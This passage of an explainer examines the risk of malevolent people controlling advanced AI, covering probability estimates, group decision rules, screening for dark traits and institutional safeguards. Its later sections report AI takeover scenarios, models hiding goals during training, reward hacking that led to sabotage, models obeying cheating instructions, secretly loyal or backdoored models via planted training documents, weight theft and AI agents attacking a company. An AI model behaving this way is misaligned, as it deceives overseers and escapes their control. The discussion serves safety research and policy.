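To get the chance of a catastrophe, we still have to multiply these figures by the remaining number, the chance that the ruler's power leads to one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power doesn't lead to catastrophe by itself, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why nothing corrects it. If there is a 40% chance that the ruler's cruel wishes last, a 50% chance that he then acts on them on a huge scale, and a 50% chance that nobody stops him, the remaining number is 10%. The mild case then falls from 0.5% to about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

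Here is what happens to that 0.05% when one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very few people end up in control | 23% | 5% to 50% | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| The decisive person is in the top 1% for malevolence | 2% | 1% to 19% | 0.02% to 0.4% |
| His cruel wishes last, and he carries them out | 10% | 1% to 50% | 0.005% to 0.2% |

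With every assumption at its highest value, the result is nearly 5%. With every one at its lowest, it is 1 in 200,000.

The chance that the ruler is malevolent would raise the result most only if it were near 19%, which the evidence doesn't support. A more realistic 2% to 6% would at most triple the result. The result therefore depends most on whether cruel wishes last and lead to action, which is also the assumption with the least evidence behind it.

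In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Seth Herd separately guesses that there is a 1% to 10% chance of a truly horrible outcome if one of the people most likely to gain control of artificial superintelligence (ASI) does so. Multiplying this by the 23% gives 0.2% to 2%. He thinks secure power would make most people better over time, so he expects the danger to come from the few whom no amount of safety or information would improve. In a LessWrong debate about the dangers of AI that obeys only one person or a small group, he guesses that fewer than 1% of people are plainly sadistic towards most others, but adds that malevolent people are overrepresented in power. If he is right, many people in the top 1% for malevolence are callous rather than cruel.

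One reply in that debate gives the example of a three-year-old who gets whatever he wants from an AI and faces difficulties only when he asks for them. He probably wouldn't grow into a good adult, and it isn't obvious that a 60-year-old ruler in the same position would improve either.

### What pooling does to a cruel minority

Now suppose 25 people rule together, and each has an independent 2% chance of being in the top 1% for malevolence. The chance that at least one of them is comes to 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. If the chance is 19% each, it is over 99%. How alarming this is depends on how the group makes decisions. The table gives the chance that malevolent members could order something cruel without anyone else's consent:

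| Who can give the order | 2% chance per member | 19% chance per member |
|---|---|---|
| Any member acting alone | 40% | 99.5% |
| One member chosen by lot | 2% | 19% |
| Any 13 members together | practically 0% | 0.02% |

If the members were all alike, perhaps because they had recruited one another, the group would act like a single person, and the chance would be 2% or 19% under any of these rules.

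Giving many people their own powerful AI is like letting any member of a group act alone. Among 1,000 owners drawn at random from the public, at least one would almost certainly be in the top 1% for malevolence. Herd fears that such a person would invent a terrible weapon, so he would rather have very few people in control. His opponent in the debate, cousin_it, thinks other people's AI would usually stop the attacker by curing his virus or shooting down his drones. Herd replies that defenders would have to beat every kind of weapon anyone ever invents. Sharing control over one AI avoids this problem, because nobody has their own system.

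Herd thinks that roughly averaging the desires of a small group would remove most of the risk of horrible values prevailing, as long as the AI ensures that no member could gain from a power struggle. But averaging protects victims only if the other members care enough about them. Suppose the 25 rulers rate a plan to torture prisoners from −10 to 10, and the AI carries it out if the total is positive. One sadist gives it 10. If the other 24 each give it −1, the total is −14 and the plan fails. If they each give it only −0.4, the total is 0.4 and the torture goes ahead. The scale also has to be fixed, or the sadist could give the plan a million points.

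Dividing resources equally is very different from averaging people's wishes, because each person still decides how to use their own share. If 1% of people would spend their share on cruelty, an equal division almost certainly puts 1% of all resources toward cruelty. Giving everything to one random person puts the same amount toward cruelty in expectation, because there is a 1% chance that all of it is spent that way. To reduce that expected amount, the other people need some say over what the cruel minority does with its share.

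Majority voting ignores how strongly people feel, so a sadist can't win just by wanting something more than others do. But he can still trade votes, for example by supporting the projects of 12 colleagues who may then let him have his prisoners. Larger electorates make such deals harder, and 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could make direct democracy more practical by combining people's preferences. Voting offers no protection, however, against cruelty that most voters support. In the survey on creating hell, 51% of the Pakistani participants agreed that we should create it if it doesn't exist, which would have been enough to win a vote, though far fewer met the stricter conditions.

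Vetoes work well against new cruelty, because one decent member can block it, but they also let one sadist block the reform of existing cruelty.

Bargaining also depends on what happens if nobody agrees. In a standard model by the mathematician John Nash, two sides choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, measured from what each would have without a deal. Suppose a sadist and a decent group are dividing 100 units of resources and would both get nothing if talks failed. They take 50 each. If the sadist can threaten to do the others 40 units' worth of harm at no cost to himself, and they receive x, the product becomes

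(x + 40)(100 − x),

which is largest when x is 30. The threat has raised his share from 50 to 70. An AI that refused to carry out threats would take this advantage away from him.

### Malice, indifference and error

Indifference, mistakes and competition might do more harm than malice. Herd argues that incompetence, ignorance and greed caused most of the suffering under past dictators. One of his examples is a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed in the following years.

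Herd also says that famines from bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, depending on how one counts deaths that rulers didn't want but accepted. That seems too high. Althaus and his co-authors counted 266 million deaths from deliberate mass violence since 1800, while the famines they left out in China and British India killed about 55 to 60 million. If Herd's ratio were right, these figures would mean that malice explains only about 6 million of the 266 million deaths, roughly the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. His other main example is that Russian nobles abused their serfs mostly out of greed. This is weak evidence, because he says he learned about the period entirely by asking AI models.

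Even if Herd is right about the past, a future ruler's character may still matter a lot. A ruler with superintelligent advice wouldn't cause a famine by accident and wouldn't need to rob anyone. Herd concludes that such a ruler's own preferences would entirely determine how he treated people. The more of history's suffering came from incompetence and greed, the less we can learn from history about how he would behave.

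Good advice might still not correct a moral mistake. One risk Herd lists is that a basically good ruler never recognises that sentient AI deserves moral concern. Choosing a kinder ruler might not help if nearly everyone would make the same mistake.

In the debate, cousin_it argues that differences in power matter more than character. King Leopold II of Belgium was good to Belgians while being horrible to the Congolese. The comparison is useful because his character was the same in both cases. But it shows only that Leopold behaved badly where little restrained him, and a kinder king might have treated both peoples well. A second example suggests that a ruler who doesn't need people's labour may still not leave them alone. The early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans, and it took their land anyway.

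Competition could make even well-meaning rulers neglect people. If several rulers with powerful AI compete economically or militarily, cousin_it expects those who spend the least on ordinary people to win. Herd replies that even 1% of a rapidly growing economy would give everyone more than people have ever had.

A simple calculation supports both of them to some extent. Suppose a ruler who reinvests all his income multiplies his resources by 1,000, and that the growth rate is proportional to the share he reinvests. Over the same period, a rival who gives away 1% of his income multiplies his by about 933, and one who gives away 10% by about 501. Giving away 1% would therefore endanger a ruler only if tiny advantages decide wars, but giving away 10% would leave him with about half the resources of a selfish rival.

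Part of the disagreement is about what counts as malice. A commenter on Herd's essay objected that someone who tortures people for profit is still evil, even if he would stop once it no longer paid. Extreme indifference is one form of malevolence.

Indifference and error look more likely than deliberate cruelty. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an ordinary ruler would cause enormous suffering through neglect or moral error. Multiplying that by the 23% chance of rule by very few gives 4.6%, about a hundred times the 0.05% from the earlier calculation. Deliberate cruelty would then have to be about a hundred times worse to cause as much expected suffering. That is conceivable, because a sadist would use his resources to cause as much pain as he could, whereas neglect causes it only as a side effect. But the more likely danger deserves more attention from someone whose main concern is losing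 a good future.

### Would an AI ruler be worse?

Human rulers may be so dangerous that an AI that seized power for itself would be less bad. Davidson argues in an essay for Forethought that judging this requires comparing the people who would actually seize power with the AI systems that would, rather than the average person with the average AI. He also gives reasons to expect AI to be nicer than people. Evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, while developers can choose what to reward and can monitor a model's behaviour and reasoning.

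Even if AI systems have better values than humans on average, the AI systems that seize power can have worse values than the humans who do. Suppose the quality of human values has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI values have an average of 1 but a standard deviation of 2, because people know less about how they will turn out. If everyone who scores below −1 seizes power, 16% of each group does so. The humans who seize power average about −1.5, and the AI systems that do average about −2.1.

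Davidson still leans towards seeing AI takeover as less bad than human takeover, partly because he thinks seizing power depends more on a willingness to break rules than on bad goals. If an AI took over, its developers would clearly have failed to make it accept human control, but they might have succeeded in giving it decent goals.

The example can include this if we assume that the 16% most willing to seize power do so, and that this willingness has a correlation of r with bad values. The humans who seize power then average −1.53r and the AI systems average 1 − 3.05r, so the AI systems are better if r is below about 0.66. At r = 0.5, they average −0.5 and the humans −0.8. Davidson also suspects that it takes a self-obsessed person with dark traits to seize power, which would make the correlation higher for humans and favour AI further.

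He acknowledges a problem with his optimism about AI. Developers increasingly train models on tasks that a computer grades, which rewards getting things done more than kindness. An AI trained mostly this way might waste much of the future, though he thinks it would still create a lot of value.

Several replies to the Forethought essay on LessWrong are more pessimistic about AI. One commenter thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, and expected that more training on results would make it hard. Another pointed out that a sufficiently clever AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, so its good behaviour would be very weak evidence that its goals were good. The Anthropic model that engaged in sabotage after learning to cheat gives some support to the worry about training on results.

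The risk of extinction is another reason to fear AI more than humans. One commenter argued that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI with unpredictable goals might cause extinction without caring. Someone replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this claim. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and if he could have replaced anyone with an AI he preferred, he might have killed over 95% of humanity. The first commenter answered that survivors could at least hope for something better later. Human rulers can also die or change their minds, although one with superintelligent AI would probably ask it to make him immortal.

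A human ruler may also care less about distant places. Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), expects that things would probably go fine even after a successful coup. He argues that a dictator with a secure position and plenty of everything has no reason for brutality except sadism, that most people aren't that sadistic, and that most people will eventually live too far away in space for him to reach. But the claim about sadism may not hold for dictators if they differ from most people, which is Davidson's point about averages. A commenter on the Forethought essay doubted that distance would help, since a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible might send out self-replicating machines to collect all the matter they could reach. He could use the same machines to harm people far away.

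An AI takeover seems more likely than a human takeover to cause extinction, but less likely to cause deliberate suffering. Another commenter listed religious dogma, revenge, envy, sadism and many other human motives for hurting people, and noted that an AI pursuing some unrelated goal would have little reason to torture anyone. Someone who thinks a future full of torture would be worse than extinction could reasonably fear a human takeover more.

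The comparison also depends on how the person gets control. One of the LessWrong commenters observed that if companies fail to protect their models, people willing to steal them will end up in control, whereas good security leaves a much better group in charge. Davidson's argument about people who seize power also doesn't fully apply to a president who already holds office when such AI arrives, though he may still be more ruthless than the average voter.

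## Could people be screened for dark traits before they gain power?

Nobody can yet screen candidates for dark traits reliably. Candidates can easily fool the cheap methods, and the alternatives that might resist faking don't work well enough. The best information about a candidate probably comes from people who have worked under them and from records of what they have done. Even that is too inaccurate for screening populations, though it could help choose between a few finalists for a very powerful post.

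### A test that liars can't pass

Althaus and Baumann propose developing manipulation-proof tests of malevolence, which a clever person can't easily pass by lying. They suggest testing candidates for head of government or chief executive, the people whose feedback guides the training of powerful AI, and the first people to have their brains copied into software. They compare such a test to a security clearance and think it could do some good even if only a few companies or government departments used it.

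Many people suspected that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent, but saying so was dangerous, and others could dismiss the accusation as slander. Althaus and Baumann hope that a trusted test would give everyone the same evidence at once. This would work only if people believed the result even when it concerned a leader they admired, and earning that trust may be harder than making the test accurate.

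They also suggest why so few people have tried to develop such tests. The research is difficult and expensive, a ruthless negotiator can be useful to a company or party, and most people think they can recognise a bad character without help.

### Questionnaires

Questionnaires are the easiest method to fool. *How much can people fake on the dark triad?* (Walker, Double and colleagues, 2022) combined experiments in which people tried to make a good impression. Participants' psychopathy scores fell by 0.40 standard deviations on average, and their scores for its callous, manipulative side fell by 0.56. Jail inmates with high levels of psychopathy have managed to score lower than college students usually do.

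If everyone above a cut-off of 2 standard deviations lowered their score by 0.56, more than three-quarters of them would go undetected, because only those who started above 2.56 would still exceed the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off to compensate would flag people who had answered honestly.

People don't hide every dark trait, though. In an experiment described in *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good* (Dolan, 2026), 104 Serbians answered a questionnaire twice, once honestly and once as if applying for a job. When they answered as applicants, their psychopathy and sadism scores fell, their Machiavellianism scores stayed the same, and their narcissism scores rose, probably because they thought employers like self-confidence. Most participants were young women, and no real job was at stake.

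Psychologists can make personality tests harder to fake by asking people to choose between two statements that sound equally good or bad, such as "I enjoy watching people argue" and "I often break promises." *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?* applies this method to dark traits, which people have more reason to hide than ordinary ones. Drasgow, Chernyshenko and colleagues wrote two dark-trait tests, one with paired statements and one with single statements, for *Development of Dark Tetrad Research Forms for the U.S. Air Force* (2020). They report that the single-statement test had "reasonable resistance to faking good", but they tested it on online workers who had nothing to gain by lying.

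*Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (Dunlop, Xia and Anglim, 2025) concludes that faking makes personality tests less accurate but that the tests still predict something useful. That may be good enough for hiring a sales manager, but it may not be for screening people who want to run a country, because they can pay experts to coach them.

### What other people notice

Colleagues and friends are a better source, partly because the candidate doesn't directly control their answers. *Assessing the dark personality traits with observer reports* (Rico-Bordera, Pineda and colleagues, 2024) combined 24 studies that compared people's own scores with ratings by someone else. The correlations were 0.47 for psychopathy, 0.44 for narcissism and 0.41 for Machiavellianism. Only one study included sadism, so there is no pooled estimate for it.

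Observers who knew the person better agreed more closely with the self-ratings of psychopathy and Machiavellianism. *An other perspective on personality*, a much larger meta-analysis of ordinary traits covering ratings of 44,178 people, found that closeness to a person hardly improved ratings of traits that people see as good or bad, such as Agreeableness. Perhaps close friends notice more but also forgive more. The meta-analysis also found that observers' ratings strongly predicted behaviour, which matters more for screening than whether they match self-ratings.

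Strangers do much worse. In *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy in thin slices*, Manson, Gervais and Bryant (2018) showed 108 student judges 90-second videos of other students meeting for the first time. The judges rated people only 0.10 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of self-reported callousness, and only if they could hear the words. Empathetic judges were no more accurate than others. Trusting judges were especially inaccurate about the people with the highest scores.

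Judges also rated white students as more psychopathic than other students, although the two groups' own scores didn't differ significantly. An interview panel could easily have biases of this kind without knowing it. Faces aren't a reliable guide either. In a study described by Dolan (2024) in *Men with dark triad traits accurately detect similar traits in others' faces*, people could infer dark traits from women's faces but not from men's.

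People who know the candidate can also lie about him. *Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality* (Walker and MacCann, 2024) asked 834 students to fill in questionnaires about themselves or an imagined friend. Students who wanted the friend to get a desirable job lowered some of the friend's scores by up to 1.35 standard deviations, about as much as others lowered their own. Those who wanted the friend to look bad raised some scores by up to 3.7 standard deviations. A rival can therefore distort a candidate's ratings even more than a loyal friend can.

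A selection panel should choose the referees itself and never rely on just one. Former subordinates are especially useful because a candidate has less reason to charm them. An interview mostly shows how well someone communicates, and the more psychopathic managers in Babiak's study were good communicators but poor team players.

### Past conduct and staged tests

Past conduct is harder to fake than interview answers because it has already happened. US investigators vetting someone for a top-secret clearance may interview the person's former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, review psychiatric records, and sometimes use a lie-detector test. Althaus and Baumann think checks this thorough could also help reveal malevolence.

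A single incident is weak evidence, because nearly everyone behaves badly sometimes. Suppose the way someone behaves in one situation correlates at only 0.2 with the way he behaves in another. His average behaviour over ten situations would then correlate with his average over ten others at

(10 × 0.2) / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.71.

Twenty years of treating subordinates well is much better evidence of good character than one kind act in front of a selection panel. It isn't proof, because a patient person with dark traits may behave well for as long as he needs other people.

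Staged tests try to observe conduct directly. The experiment in which students could kill bugs in a coffee grinder was one, and the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's predecessor, used others during the Second World War. In one of these, recruits had ten minutes to build a large wooden frame with two helpers. The helpers were staff members who were lazy and insulting on purpose, so assessors could see how a recruit treated people who annoyed him. But the assessors' overall ratings mostly correlated weakly with later judgments of the recruits' work.

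Althaus and Baumann say, based on a quick reading of the literature, that the few existing performance-based personality tests seem to have low validity. Such a test would be even less useful if it were well known. If candidates had to pass it to become president, every serious candidate would know that the annoying helpers were part of the test.

### Brain scans

A brain scan might show that someone feels pleasure, or no distress, when he sees another person in pain. Althaus and Baumann suggest that such signs could be particularly hard to fake, but they add that developing such a test would probably take a lot of scientific progress.

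Research since then gives little reason to expect a working test soon. Jarkko Jalava and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies of brain structure in psychopathy and found that nearly two-thirds of the results were null. Earlier reviews had mostly left these out, which made the evidence look much more consistent than it was.

Brain activity may also be easier to fake than it seems, because a candidate could secretly try to empathize during a scan. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 psychopathic offenders while they watched videos of hands touching or hurting each other. The offenders' brains responded less than other men's, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the videos felt.

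Researchers would also have to develop the test using known psychopaths, who are mostly prisoners, so it might miss a callous politician with excellent self-control.

### Letting AI read what someone has written

AI could look for signs of dark traits in years of a person's emails, speeches and posts. Older methods used formulas based on counts of particular kinds of words. *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (2025) tested such formulas on Reddit users and found no significant correlation between the results and the users' questionnaire scores for psychopathy or narcissism. For psychopathy, this may be because the formulas focus on its impulsive, antisocial side, while the questionnaire focuses on a more self-controlled form.

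Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate ordinary personality traits from people's Facebook posts, and the estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average. Today's models are far more capable and may be more accurate. But politicians already have speechwriters, and a candidate who expects this analysis can have an AI rewrite everything he publishes.

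Old private messages would be much more revealing, because people wrote them without expecting to be tested, but they are also the most invasive evidence to collect. If a ruler with dark traits gained power anyway, a system that reads everyone's messages for signs of bad character would be extremely useful to them.

### How often would a positive result be right?

Suppose a test catches 80% of people in the top 1% for malevolence and clears 95% of everyone else. Among 10,000 members of the public, it would flag 80 of the 100 real cases and 495 of the other 9,900 people. Only 80 of the 575 people it flagged, or 14%, would be real cases. If the share of real cases in a group is p, the share among those flagged is

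0.8p / (0.8p + 0.05(1 − p)).

| Share of real cases in the group | Share among people flagged | Share among people cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the general public) | 14% | 0.2% |
| 2% (top leaders, if dark traits help slightly in gaining power) | 25% | 0.4% |
| 6% (top leaders, with the highest correlation the studies support) | 51% | 1.3% |
| 19% (top leaders, if dark traits help far more than studies suggest) | 79% | 4.7% |

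Screening every adult in the United States with this test would wrongly flag about 13 million people. Most of them would never have held any power, so flagging them would cause harm with almost no benefit.

Screening five finalists for one post is much easier to justify. If each has a 2% chance of being a real case, there is about a 22% chance that the test wrongly flags at least one of them. The selectors can choose a finalist who wasn't flagged, which lowers the chance that the winner is a real case from 2% to 0.4%. Screening is worthwhile here even though three-quarters of flagged finalists would be innocent, because passing over a good candidate does little harm if another is nearly as good. The same reasoning applies to choosing whose brain to copy, since thousands of other people could do the job.

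Selectors who don't want to lose a good candidate can test a flagged finalist again. If he also failed a second test of the same quality, the chance that he is a real case would rise from 25% to 84%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. They wouldn't be independent if both tests relied on referees whom he had charmed in the same way.

No existing method is known to be as accurate as this imaginary test. If scores follow the normal curve, a test needs a correlation of about 0.8 with the real trait to catch 80% of the top 1% while clearing 95% of everyone else. A test with a correlation of 0.47, the figure for observers' ratings of psychopathy, would catch only about a third. Using it on the five finalists would lower the chance of a malevolent winner from 2% to about 1.4%. This small improvement might still be worth having for a post with enough power.

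### What existing vetting has achieved

Governments already vet many people in sensitive posts, but mostly for unreliability, debt or disloyalty. A United States programme checks the records of people who will handle nuclear weapons before they start, and has supervisors watch them afterwards. In 1977 it removed about 5,000 of roughly 119,000 people, for reasons including drug use, negligence and mental problems. Nobody knows how many of them would have done any harm. Locks and rules that require two people to act together also prevent unauthorised launches, so the absence of such launches isn't good evidence that the screening works.

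Most American police forces give applicants a personality test and an interview with a psychologist. Martin Sellbom and colleagues (2007) found that some test scores predicted officers' later misconduct, but not strongly. Studies like this can follow only people who got the job, so they can't show how rejected applicants would have behaved.

Lie detectors have a worse record. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while selling secrets to Moscow. In 2003 a committee of the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. It calculated that a polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people.

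These programmes also don't cover the people with the most power. American presidents and members of Congress don't need a security clearance, because winning the election gives them access to secrets. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that an order to fire came from a sane president, and the Air Force later discharged him.

### Abuse, unfairness and deception

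Governments have used psychiatry against their opponents. Soviet psychiatrists declared the dissident general Pyotr Grigorenko mentally ill, and he spent years in psychiatric hospitals. American psychiatrists who examined him after he left the Soviet Union found no mental illness. Althaus and Baumann accept that a government could brand its opponents as psychopaths in the same way. Better science might make false accusations easier to disprove where courts and journalists are free, but elsewhere a respected test would only make them more convincing. Letting voters or a board consider a test result is therefore safer than letting it disqualify anyone automatically.

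Another objection is that a test for malevolence would punish people for traits they didn't choose. Dark traits are partly genetic, and a person who has them may never have hurt anyone. Althaus and Baumann reply that employers already select for intelligence, which is also partly innate. Nobody has a right to be president either, so turning someone down for that job is very different from refusing to let him drive a bus. Such a test may still be illegal. In 2005 a US appeals court ruled that Rent-A-Center had broken disability law by giving employees who wanted promotion a test that psychologists also use to diagnose mental illness. Relying on past conduct avoids much of the fairness objection, because people have more control over their actions than over their traits.

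A positive result could also ruin the life of someone who would never have been dangerous. It would do less damage if it meant only that the person was unsuitable for a few extremely powerful posts, and less still if they could withdraw without anyone finding out. But secrecy would defeat one purpose of the test, which is to warn everyone about dangerous candidates. A reasonable compromise might be to publish results only for people who insist on standing for high office.

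The people it is most important to screen out are probably the best at passing the tests. A test that catches 80% of volunteers with dark traits in a laboratory might catch very few candidates who have spent their careers hiding such traits, and those who passed would then have apparent proof of good character. Screening still helps by keeping out people who are careless about hiding their traits, but voters and boards shouldn't trust a candidate more just for passing.

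Screening also wouldn't reach many of the most dangerous people. An autocrat wouldn't agree to a test, and an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI is one of the most likely ways for a few people to gain control. AI companies are a more realistic place to start, because a board can require an assessment before anyone becomes chief executive or controls the most powerful models, though a founder who controls the board could refuse.

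Whoever runs the tests would gain power over everyone who has to take them. J. Edgar Hoover, who led the FBI for almost half a century, kept secret files on politicians, and many of them were afraid of him. Letting rival parties appoint separate panels would help. If each of three panels had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two were corrupt would be 2.8%. If one person appointed all three, they could all be corrupt for the same reason, so three panels would be barely safer than one.

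## What else could keep malevolent people from controlling AI?

Other measures limit what anyone can do with powerful AI, so they could work even if nobody knows who is malevolent. They include old institutions, such as parliaments and courts, and new safeguards, such as AI models that refuse to help with a coup and outside experts who work inside AI companies. Many are already in use, mostly for other reasons, but a ruler or chief executive who wants to get around them often has some power to weaken them.

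### Separation of powers

Under a separation of powers, different people make the laws, run the government and judge disputes, so a president needs the cooperation of people he can't dismiss. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Within about three hours, 190 members got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitutional court later removed him from office. This fits the evidence that individual leaders matter less where institutions restrain them.

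But the court credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Obedient AI soldiers wouldn't have held back, so parliaments and courts may need some control over military AI, for instance through systems that stop obeying a president once a court has ruled against him.

Nearly every democracy separates powers to some degree, and Althaus and Baumann think it plausible that many of the best political safeguards against malevolent leaders already exist. These safeguards often fail when an elected leader dismantles them legally. Tom Davidson gave Hungary as an example in his interview with 80,000 Hours. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party won about 53% of the vote but 68% of the seats, enough to write a new constitution without any other party's support.

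### Election rules and choice by lot

Election rules can make it harder to win with only a devoted minority. Suppose 40% of voters support a ruthless left-wing candidate, 35% support a ruthless right-wing one, and 25% support a moderate, who is everyone else's second choice. If each person votes for one candidate and the one with the most votes wins, the left-winger wins, even though 60% of voters prefer the moderate to him. Under approval voting, people can vote for as many candidates as they like. The moderate then wins if his own supporters vote only for him and more than a fifth of the other candidates' supporters also vote for him.

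Ranked-choice voting, which Australia has used for its lower house for over a century, doesn't always help moderates. It eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, who in this example is the moderate. Something similar happened in Alaska's 2022 special election, when the candidate who would have beaten each rival head to head was eliminated first. Approval voting is much rarer, though St. Louis adopted it for its primaries in 2020.

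Politicians with dark traits tend to appeal to aggressive voters but not to the public at large, so rules that reward broad support might keep them out. Nobody has shown that such rules do, however, and a patient, charming candidate could pose as a moderate.

Choosing officials by lot gives ruthless people no advantage. If competition for power raises the share of leaders who are in the public's top 1% for malevolence from 1% to 2%, a lottery would bring it back to 1%. Althaus and Baumann point this out in a footnote and say the same of hereditary monarchy, though that claim is more doubtful because dark traits are partly heritable and the founders of dynasties were often ruthless. They add that a good selection procedure could do better than chance.

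In 2016 Ireland set up an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair. It recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. The German-speaking part of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Such bodies mostly advise, so there is little evidence about how randomly chosen people would handle real power. Their members also depend on experts to explain the issues. If they came to rely on an AI system instead, whoever controlled that system could steer them.

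### Models that refuse to help

An AI that refused to help anyone seize power could replace some of the protection that reluctant soldiers and officials provide now. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse even when Anthropic asks. Claude is supposed to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people have always needed to seize power. It should consider whether someone is gaining power fairly or by fraud and coercion, whether courts and the press could still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. The constitution absolutely forbids Claude from helping anyone try to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

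OpenAI's rules are less specific. In its 2018 charter, it promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In a late-2025 version of its Model Spec, it ruled out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes".

Written rules don't guarantee that AI will refuse harmful instructions. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) had people and AI models carry out instructions to report dice rolls or income on someone else's behalf. Most people refused when told to cheat as much as possible, while the models usually obeyed. Explicitly forbidding the models to cheat reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it. The models are now old, and cheating at dice is much less serious than a coup, but the result shows that AI can be more obedient than the people it replaces.

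A user could also divide a plan into tasks that look harmless, such as writing payroll software for a new security force, which looks like any other payroll software. And a government that dislikes one company's rules can look for another supplier. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let them be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

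The people who train the model can get around the rule most easily. Anthropic tells Claude that it may stop helping if the company's leaders engage in extreme misconduct, but that it must not deceive them, sabotage their work or resist retraining. This is reasonable, because a model that fought its developers whenever it thought they were wicked would be very dangerous if it was mistaken. But the restriction also allows a malevolent leader who controls the training to remove the rule.

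### Checks for hidden loyalties

A leader could also leave the rule in place but train the model to make a secret exception for him. Auditors can look for such an exception by testing the model in many situations, searching its training data and examining its internal activity. As Davidson and his interviewer at 80,000 Hours discuss, testing alone may fail if the auditors don't know what triggers the exception.

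The best evidence that audits can work is an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. So auditors probably need much more access than ordinary users have. However, the hidden aim was fairly crude, and nobody was trying to obstruct the audit.

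Hiding something in the training data may be easy. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever their input contained a particular phrase. Loyalty to a person is far more complicated than gibberish, so training a model to have it might take many more documents.

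AI companies already test their models for hidden aims, mainly because they worry about aims that arise by accident. If they leave more of this testing to AI, a secretly loyal model could approve successors with the same loyalty. Using models from several developers as auditors would make this less likely.

### Security and shared control

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without the developer's permission and train it to drop its rules. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter protections for its most capable models, including two-person approval for access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. If the weights take up a terabyte and only a megabyte can leave each second, copying them takes more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice.

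Those protections weren't meant to stop the most capable governments or sophisticated insiders. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024) described 38 ways to steal weights and concluded that companies couldn't yet defend themselves against the most capable states. Better security also wouldn't stop a malevolent person who already runs the company.

Sharing control among several people could help. Cryptographers can split a key into five pieces so that any three, but no fewer, can unlock a system. The organisation that manages the internet's address system protects its most important key in a similar way. If each of five keyholders had an independent 2% chance of being malevolent, the chance that three or more were malevolent would be less than 0.01%. But those chances wouldn't be independent if the chief executive had appointed all five. The keyholders would also have to control what the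 AI does, since protecting its weights doesn't stop a chief executive from giving orders to a model that is already running.

Davidson suggests a different way to share control once AI does most of the research. A company could automate each team separately and have people oversee each one, instead of letting all the AI systems report to one person. He also thinks power grabs are less likely if the company publishes its analysis of the risks, including the risks its own staff pose.

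Formal control of a company can be weaker than it looks. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Whatever the merits of the board's decision, it couldn't enforce it over the employees' opposition. If AI did the employees' work, the outcome would depend on whether the AI obeyed the board or the chief executive.

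### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators can check whether a company's account of its own AI is true. Before the latest agreements, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

In September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment. Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would also have "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving such access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

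The terms differ considerably. Here are those for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo Research at OpenAI:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment team has | What they need for an agreed set of questions |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Freely with approved employees only |
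| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly how these conditions limit its work. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one condition is that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

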